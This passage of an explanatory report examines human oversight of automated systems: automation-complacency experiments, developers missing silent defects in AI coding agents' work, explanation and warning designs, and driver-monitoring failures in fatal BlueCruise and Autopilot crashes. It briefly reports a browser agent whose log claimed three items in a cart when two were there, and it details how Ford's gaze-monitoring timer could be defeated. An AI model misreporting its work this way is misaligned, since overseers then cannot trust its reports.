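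*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up in more detail, as run with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, each a shift in one of four gauges. At high reliability the automated routine caught 14 (87.5 per cent), leaving two for the person, and at low reliability it caught nine (56.25 per cent), leaving seven. Half of the constant group had high reliability throughout and half had low, while the variable group alternated between the two. Both groups therefore had to catch an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block.

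After the fourth block, the variable group detected more than 80 per cent of these failures. The constant group's detection rate stayed low, and the difference was statistically significant in every block from the second onwards. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off to simulate a catastrophic failure. The constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

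Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions or only nine. People neglected even a routine that missed nearly half the malfunctions, as long as it kept missing the same number. The rarity of failures can't explain this result, because the two groups had the same number of failures to find on average. The researchers' explanation is that people form a view of a system early on and have no reason to revise that view if the system behaves consistently.

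The researchers had warned the participants that the routine was not completely reliable, but had also told them to focus on steering and fuel. In the 1993 article, people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to depend heavily on competition for attention, and it can be quite reasonable to watch a machine less closely when it appears to be working well. An employer who gives an overseer other work partly determines how much that person will miss. The experiment is less useful for estimating how much, because most real systems fail far less often than one time in eight.

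Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to both. They found that both affect experts as well as novices, and that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This is discouraging for any rule that relies on making overseers aware of automation bias, as the EU AI Act partly does. Training that fails to prevent the bias may still help people find errors, however.

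### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task with many steps, such as writing and testing a program, and hands over the finished work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee such agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how experienced developers take shortcuts by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are automatic checks on small parts of a program.

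In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when code passes automatic checks but is still wrong. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that made the checks fail, and one with a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a requirement. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality.

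Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at four or five out of five. Most of them had done some checking, as the table shows.

| What participants did about a silent defect | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
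| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 33 | 32 |
| Aimed a check at a requirement of the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

In one task the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. To think of that test, a person has to work out how the code might be wrong, which is much of the work they handed to the agent. Some participants asked the same agent to check its own code.

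Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. In the second round, participants checked no more often but recognised and fixed significantly more defects. This is some evidence that feedback can improve detection, although one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers fits Bainbridge's view that oversight draws on skills people acquire by doing the work themselves.

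The researchers planted these defects, and some were much harder to find than others. Participants fixed 8 per cent in one task and 75 per cent in another. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, a very high rate, and research on rare targets suggests that people would miss a larger share if an agent seldom failed. But several participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

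### What a revert rate can show

A much larger study of developers at work found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they are added. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

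The number of reviewers grew much more slowly, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

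This evidence deserves some weight, because if the company had let through many more changes that immediately broke something important, its developers would probably have had to undo a larger share of all changes. Perhaps the human reviews that disappeared had caught few defects, or the automated reviewers caught the same ones.

But before a defective change can be reverted, someone has to notice the defect, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose that 4 per cent of changes are defective and developers find and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 2 per cent. If the defective share doubles to 8 per cent but developers find and revert only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2 per cent, while the share of changes with undetected defects has tripled from 2 to 6 per cent.

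The number of reverts can rise even when the revert rate is flat or falling. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so reverts fell as a share of pull requests. They caution that these measures cover a short period and miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

The two studies are therefore compatible. People may miss most silent defects while their company sees few reverts, either because the agent introduces few of them or because nobody has noticed them yet. To find out which, the company could have independent experts re-examine a random sample of the changes it accepted. Without such a check, it can't use a low revert rate to prove that its oversight works.

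Code review has thinned outside this company too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged open-source pull requests that people made with AI received no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by roughly half since early 2024, including on code with no detectable AI involvement.

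### Explanations

Having a system explain its reasoning, so that the overseer can judge it, may not help the overseer catch errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of AI advice. The explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. But people overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If an override counts as reporting a failure, *d*′ was about 0.3 in both conditions, so people could hardly tell right advice from wrong with or without explanations.

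Explanations seem to help when they make answers easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning for this, which is that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of accepting it. So a program that finds a clause in a contract would do better to show the reviewer the clause than to describe how it searched.

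The same problem arises with records of an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people could read a detailed log of the agent's steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts that ran to completion ended in a wrong answer. In another task, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, though the cart in the browser held only two.

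The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. The samples are small, but the result suggests that an oversight tool should not be judged by how confident its users feel.

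### Confidence displays and warnings

A system can also display a confidence level for each output. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) cites several studies in which conveying uncertainty reduced people's reliance on AI. Less reliance is an improvement only if people reject mainly the wrong outputs. A confidence display can help them do that if wrong outputs get lower confidence levels, but a high level on a wrong output gives the overseer one more reason to accept it.

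General warnings often fail to prevent over-reliance. People in the flight simulation knew that the routine could fail, and people in the programming study knew that the checks were incomplete. A visible failure is a much more specific warning, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily identified faulty work when the checks failed. When a silent defect came in the task immediately after such a failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct solution came in between, they fixed only one of 11. If this effect is real, a single success is enough to restore trust, but the second group had only six people, so the effect may be much smaller than it appears here.

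### Committing to a judgement first

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the system's answer. Designers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. The most common one requires people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

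According to *AI Watchdog*, these measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But three of them failed to reduce bias in a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among participants less inclined to effortful thinking. Users also tend to find the most effective versions frustrating, so an organisation may be tempted to switch them off.

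The main drawback of forming a judgment before seeing the system's output is the time it takes. Recording a first impression of an X-ray takes a radiologist little longer than reading it, but forming an independent view of a large program means redoing much of the agent's work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each, too little to grade an answer themselves and then compare it with the machine's mark.

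## The duty to watch continuously: drivers using driver-assist systems

A driver whose car steers itself may have only a few seconds to notice that the car is not going to brake. The driver also has no separate outputs to check, unlike someone checking machine-graded answers.

Partial driving automation, such as Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Autopilot, steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes it as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. More than half of the 2023 vehicles from nine large carmakers had the equipment for partial automation, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB's report on two BlueCruise crashes.

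The driver has to detect both hazards on the road and any failure of the system to respond to them. Such a failure often has no sign of its own, because the car keeps going. The driver remains fully responsible, unlike the "user-in-charge" of a self-driving car under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act.

### The San Antonio crash

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode ran into a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph where the limit was 70, and neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked or steered before the impact.

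At that speed a car covers about 167 metres in five seconds. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. At least some of its rear lights were probably on. Another driver had come upon it between 5 and 15 seconds earlier and changed lanes in time.

A camera on the Ford's steering column recorded where its driver was looking during the last five seconds. The distances below are calculated from the car's speed.

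| Where the driver looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda at the start of the glance |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation screen | 1.4 seconds | 167 metres |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 120 metres |
| Navigation screen | 1.6 seconds | 107 metres |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 53 metres |
| Navigation screen | 1.0 second | 40 metres |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 7 metres |

The Ford driver watched the road for one second out of five. A car braking as hard as a dry road allows needs about 57 metres to stop from 74.7 mph, and the driver needs time to react first. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, and 1.5 seconds after looking for less than 1.1 seconds. On those figures, the Ford driver might barely have stopped in time if he had recognised the Honda at the start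 of his first glance at the road. By his second glance, he was only 1.6 seconds from the Honda, so he would have hit it before he could respond, or just as he began to.

People can recognise a hazard in 0.4 seconds, but mainly when they expect one. In another experiment the NTSB cites, people watching brief clips of road scenes missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards when only one scene in a hundred contained a hazard. The motorway was nearly empty, so the driver had little reason to expect a stopped car.

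He was following directions to a charging station. He had driven the car more than 11,000 miles, and police found no sign that he was drunk. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told them. The car had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculated that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas law presumes impairment, which may explain why he had stopped there.

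The car's cruise control did not brake because Ford had designed it to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. The sensors can misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and braking for nothing is dangerous on a motorway. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, acts only if the combined camera and radar data indicate a hazard with high confidence. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to recognise a stationary vehicle at night at motorway speed.

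In signal detection terms, Ford had set a strict criterion to limit false alarms and accepted more misses, relying on the driver to catch them. That can be a sensible design, but the owner's manual left out one of the failures that drivers were responsible for catching. It warned that the system might not detect unlit vehicles at night, but did not mention that the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph.

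### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars in the left lane of a motorway in Philadelphia. One had apparently broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. Both of those drivers died. The Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and again nobody braked or steered.

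The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. An image from two seconds before the crash showed her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Yet the monitoring system recorded her as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds and classified her as attentive with high confidence.

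To test how this could happen, investigators seated a man of similar height in the same model of car, matched his posture to the image and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera captured his eyes but not the phone that was blocking his view.

The car's sensors detected the nearer stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, from about 15 metres away. The system gave this detection a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The system requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, too late to help.

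The road's geometry allowed a clear view of the stopped cars for about five seconds at the Ford's speed, or nearly eight at the speed limit. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver travelling at the limit would probably have had time to react. That conclusion is less certain than in San Antonio, because another car was ahead of the Ford and may have blocked the view until it swerved out of the way shortly before the crash. The Ford's main recorder stored only the last two seconds of data before the crash, so investigators could not determine when the stopped cars became visible.

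### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB named each driver's failure to respond as the probable cause, "stemming from overreliance" on the automation. In Philadelphia, it also cited the effects of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and probable phone use. It listed the system's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio. In Philadelphia, it listed the driver's speed and Ford's poor integration of its speed control. Ford's speed-limiting cruise control was optional in BlueCruise, and drivers who used it could set it to 20 mph above the limit.

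The investigators included the weaknesses in Ford's driver monitoring in their findings but not in either statement of cause. As in Tempe, they listed the person's lapse first and the conditions that made it likely further down.

But their recommendations are mostly about those conditions. They asked Ford to make the monitoring in new cars detect accumulated short distractions, distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it, and issue alerts that draw drivers' eyes from the road as briefly as possible. They also asked Ford to limit speeding and to keep emergency braking, which drivers could disable, switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use. They recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and that the Department of Transportation issue design guidelines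 that include maximum speeds suited to what each system can do.

The NTSB cannot impose any of this. In its April 2026 letters, it asked each recipient to reply within 90 days (NTSB, 2026). In 2020, it had already asked NHTSA to work with SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and then to make them compulsory. NHTSA has done research but has not set a standard, and SAE International never replied to the NTSB.

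The NTSB also recommends that cars with partial automation notify their makers of reportable crashes and record what the system was doing, which would help carmakers find out when their systems fail. An individual driver sees at most one crash, so only the maker or the regulator can notice that a system repeatedly fails to detect stopped cars. Ford's cars did not automatically notify the company when an airbag went off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, while Tesla, which relies much more on data sent by its cars, reported 2,439. Tesla's figure may partly reflect more crashes, but the NTSB thinks the gap is too large to be explained only by differences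 between the systems.

### How driver monitoring works

Older systems use turning force on the steering wheel as a sign of attention, and warn the driver if a sensor detects none for a while. This is a weak test, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while watching a film. In the first fatal crash with partial automation that the NTSB investigated, near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Tesla's Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

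Newer systems use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. Ford's software divided the car's interior and windows into zones and counted drivers as attentive only when they looked toward the windscreen. If the driver looked elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the car showed a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still did not look back, the warnings became more urgent, and eventually the car braked to about 6 mph or to a stop.

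The timer's weakness was that it reset whenever the system saw the driver look at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could look away for 4.8 of every 5 seconds indefinitely without a warning. At 75 mph, the car would travel 160 metres between glances. Because the San Antonio driver glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each, the system classified him as attentive until impact.

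Euro NCAP, a European safety-rating programme for new cars, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings. The table compares those conditions, as the NTSB describes them, with the system in the two Fords.

| What the monitoring must handle | Ford system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP condition |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected once they total 10 seconds out of 30 |
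| Looking back at the road | 0.2 seconds resets the timer | 2 seconds needed to reset the count |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver probably looked away for more than ten of his last 30 seconds, so a system that met these conditions might have warned him again. But if looking at the road for two seconds resets the count, a determined driver could still spend more than three-quarters of the time looking elsewhere, in glances of just under three seconds. The conditions also affect only a car's rating, and no carmaker is legally required to meet them.

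The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, began rating partial automation in 2024. It tests how accurately a system tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether a weight attached to the steering wheel can fool it. Both the IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with rival systems, so a good rating does not guarantee that the monitoring will detect an inattentive driver.

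Binding rules exist mainly outside the United States. Since 2024, the European Union has required new models to have a system that warns distracted drivers, and since July 2026 it has required one in all new cars. UN Regulation 171, which came into force in 2024, covers driver-assistance systems in the countries that apply it. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged, to warn with increasing urgency if not, and to stop in a controlled way if the driver never responds. Ford's system already broadly did all of this, so the value of such rules depends heavily on details such as how long a driver must look at the road before the timer resets.

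### What monitoring achieves

A warning can make a driver look up. The San Antonio driver must have looked at the road after each of his two alerts, because neither progressed to the next stage, but he soon went back to the navigation screen. In a recent study of real driving by Mueller and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, drivers using systems that required hands on the wheel averaged one initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles, or about one every three minutes at 60 mph. The warnings were evidently not enough to establish the habit that the makers' instructions assume.

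The design of the steering also affects how much attention drivers pay. Reagan and colleagues found that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a newer system that could steer for longer without a break than with an older one from the same carmaker. Fuchs and colleagues found that drivers stay more engaged if the car lets them share the steering and keeps to the centre of the lane less precisely, because they can feel that the system is imperfect. Drivers don't get this benefit from hands-free systems.

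No camera can detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. In an experiment by Victor and colleagues, some drivers saw a hazard ahead and did nothing because they expected the car to deal with it. These studies mostly measure where people look and what else they do, not how many crashes monitoring prevents.

The safety benefit of partial automation is also doubtful. A 2024 IIHS study found that cars with it had no lower crash rate than the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. The cars were Nissans and BMWs from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. But if automated steering adds convenience and not safety, a carmaker can't easily justify the extra inattention by arguing that the system prevents other crashes.

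### Benavides v. Tesla

Courts have to decide how much a driver's inattention excuses the carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him. McGee settled with the plaintiffs, who then took Tesla to trial.

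In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. They said the car should have had geofencing to stop McGee using Autopilot on a road it was not designed for, a camera to check that he was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that they also criticised the name "Autopilot" as misleading about what the system could do.

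Tesla said that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers are not liable for whatever harm reckless drivers cause. The most detailed defence of this position is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed with three other trade groups. McGee had his foot on the accelerator and was steering with one hand, which overrode the car's safety features, and the brief contends that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by what was known when the car was made. The brief says that the missing features were not standard then, and that braking for objects beside the road would have caused more unnecessary braking. It also says that a maker need not warn of dangers as obvious as distracted driving, and that huge awards will discourage carmakers from adding safety technology at all.

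The argument about the accelerator is the strongest of these. If McGee would have looked for his phone in any car, better monitoring of Autopilot would have made no difference. The plaintiffs' case makes more sense if he took his eyes off the road because he trusted the car to handle it. The argument from industry practice is weaker, at least for geofencing and monitoring. In 2017, two years before McGee's crash, the NTSB responded to the Williston crash by recommending that makers of partial automation restrict it to suitable conditions and find a better way than measuring steering force to tell whether drivers were paying attention. Also, if common practice were a complete defence, carmakers could avoid liability by all leaving out the same feature.

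US District Judge Beth Bloom had dismissed some claims before the trial, but let the jury consider punitive damages because it could reasonably find that Tesla had acted in "reckless disregard of human life" (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

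Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The punitive damages would then be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

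The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages of fault describe how much each party contributed to the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved. A company can knowingly take a serious risk even if someone else's carelessness contributes more to the crash. Whether the evidence showed that Tesla did so is a separate issue for the appeal.

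The victims in this case were bystanders but, according to Marquette Law School, most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. Under the comparative fault rules of most US states, a driver who was 67 per cent responsible would recover nothing. The same division of fault can therefore cost Tesla $243 million or nothing, depending on whether the victim is a bystander or the driver. This weakens the incentive to design for inattentive drivers, who are among the people most at risk from their own inattention.

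### The criminal case in Tempe

The woman in the driver's seat of Uber's prototype self-driving car in Tempe had much the same duty as someone using BlueCruise: to watch the road constantly and brake if the system did not. She was the only party to face criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

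She pleaded guilty, so no jury decided how long a careful person could have kept watching a car that nearly always drove itself. People often cite her case as an example of what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they hardly control. The description only partly fits, because she could have put her phone away even though she could not have changed Uber's design.

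### Warned drivers and inviting designs

Carmakers say the driver has been told what to do and has agreed to do it. Ford's manual states: "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." The driver decides when to switch the system on, can take over at any moment, and is the only person present when it fails. Both BlueCruise crashes give this argument some support. The San Antonio driver had 12 seconds to see a stopped car that another driver avoided. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and speeding, which would have been dangerous in any car.

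But drivers mostly learn how a system behaves by using it. With each uneventful trip, they grow more confident that the car can manage without them, which is how automation complacency develops. A paragraph in the manual does little to counter thousands of miles of experience. In another study by Mueller and colleagues, between 12 and 52 per cent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their partial automation as fully self-driving, though all of these systems required constant supervision. A difference that large suggests that manufacturers' choices affect how drivers behave.

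Both arguments can be right, because they concern different people's duties. It is realistic to require a driver to look at the road, stay sober and leave the phone alone. Drivers can choose to do these things, and a car can partly check whether they do. It is much less realistic to assume that every driver will stay ready for a failure that may happen once in years of driving. A carmaker knows that some drivers will not, and can decide how long a glance resets the timer or whether the system works at 27 mph over the limit. If it chooses badly, a driver's promise to pay attention shouldn't relieve it of responsibility.

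Regulators can also require the car to do some of the detecting. A US rule that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires automatic emergency braking to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Above that speed, the system must brake but need not prevent a collision. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the same distance as a car travelling at 62 mph. By one estimate the NTSB cites, that reduction in speed would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

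## The duty to respond when called: self-driving cars and remote operators

A person using partial driving automation has to watch the road because the car may fail without warning. A self-driving car monitors the road itself and calls for a person only if it needs one. Such a call is much easier to notice than a hazard the car has missed, because the call can be loud and nobody has to watch for it. But the car can't call for help with a problem it hasn't detected.

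### The user-in-charge

Under section 46 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone in a self-driving vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so. According to the Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, this person must stay awake and in the driving seat, hold a licence, keep within the limits for alcohol and drugs, and be able to take over when the car asks. They don't have to look at the road, and they can use the car's built-in screen for other activities, but not a mobile phone.

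In return, the user-in-charge does not commit an offence because of how the car drives itself. A company called the authorised self-driving entity takes responsibility for the driving, and regulators can fine the company or suspend the car's authorisation. If the car causes an accident while driving itself, the car's insurer compensates the victims and can then recover the money from others at fault, such as the manufacturer.

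The immunity has four exceptions. It ends when the time for responding to a call runs out. It doesn't cover offences that arise from where the car is standing after the user has chosen to get out, or from unpaid tolls. Users also lose it if the car drives itself outside its authorised locations or circumstances because of tampering that they did or knew about. Only the first exception depends on noticing a signal from the car. If the government changes or withdraws the car's authorisation, the immunity continues as long as the user did not know about the change and could not reasonably have been expected to know, which is a test of constructive knowledge.

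Section 46 did not take effect when the Act became law in 2024, and the Department was still collecting evidence on the detailed rules in March 2026.

### A transition demand, step by step

Under the Act, the call is a transition demand, and the time the user has to respond is the transition period. The table shows the stages of a demand from beginning to end.

| Stage | What the car must do | What the user must do | Is the user criminally responsible for how the car drives? |
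|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | Drive safely and legally | Stay awake, fit to drive and in the seat | No |
| Demand | Give a signal that any lawful user can perceive, as far as is practicable | Notice it | No |
| Transition period | Keep driving safely and legally | Work out what is happening and take control | No, until the user takes control |
| End of the period | Give a further signal | Be in control | Yes |
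| No response | Deal safely with the situation, for instance by stopping | Take control, though late | Yes, except for an offence that results from the car failing to deal safely with the lack of response |

The user may take over in a situation the car created, such as driving too close to a lorry. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), extends the immunity to an offence resulting from something the car did earlier, provided the user's own driving since then has not fallen below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

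The requirement that the car keep driving during the transition period matters most when the car develops a fault. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), tiny rounding errors had caused the software to treat its position as lost. Somebody watching a film could not have taken over in 2.5 seconds. The British rules avoid relying on that person, but only if the car still has enough working equipment to keep driving.

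California expects more of the person in the seat. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of regulations from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines a "fallback-ready user" as someone receptive both to a request to intervene and to evident system failures. A burst tyre would presumably count as evident, but a person who is free to look away may disagree with a prosecutor about what else does. The British approach avoids that argument by making responsibility depend on a signal whose time the car can record.

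### Ten seconds and the takeover studies

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without a driver's supervision, gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a transition demand, which is the car's request that the driver take over. The car must give clear visual and audible warnings during that time. If nobody responds, it must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, bringing itself safely to a stop. At 70 mph, a car travels about 313 metres in 10 seconds.

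The British Act sets no figure for how long a user has to respond. In December 2025 the Department for Transport asked whether there should be one, what it should be, and whether it should vary with the situation or the user. Ten seconds has become an international benchmark, but the draft UN regulation on automated driving systems, as it stood that month, set no minimum and left manufacturers to justify their own figure.

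*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds, well below 10 seconds, though the means for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. People responded more slowly if they were holding a device or doing a task that took their eyes off the road, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. These findings support the British decision to allow use of the built-in screen, which switches off when the car issues a takeover demand, while keeping the ban on phones.

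The slowest responses matter more to the law than the average, because every user has to meet the deadline. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people resume control on a simulated motorway when there was no emergency. They took 2.0 to 25.8 seconds (median 4.6) with nothing else to do, and 3.2 to 21.0 seconds (median 6.1) when reading a magazine. Reading raised the median by 1.5 seconds, but the slowest response came from someone who wasn't reading.

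This doesn't prove that anyone needed 25 seconds. Nobody was in danger and there was no deadline, so some people probably took their time, and escalating warnings might have hurried them. But people in a simulator expect something to happen, while a commuter who hasn't heard the warning in three months may not understand it at first.

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted faster but generally drove worse.

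### Regaining control and regaining awareness

Most of these times measure how long a person takes to touch the controls or switch off the automation, but understanding the traffic takes longer. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated road scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. People placed the cars more accurately with longer viewing times, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgement of the cars' relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

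Drivers take even longer to recover steady steering. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after the automation switched off. The plant operators Bainbridge described also needed time to adjust, but over a longer period, and they came in early to get a feel for the process before taking control.

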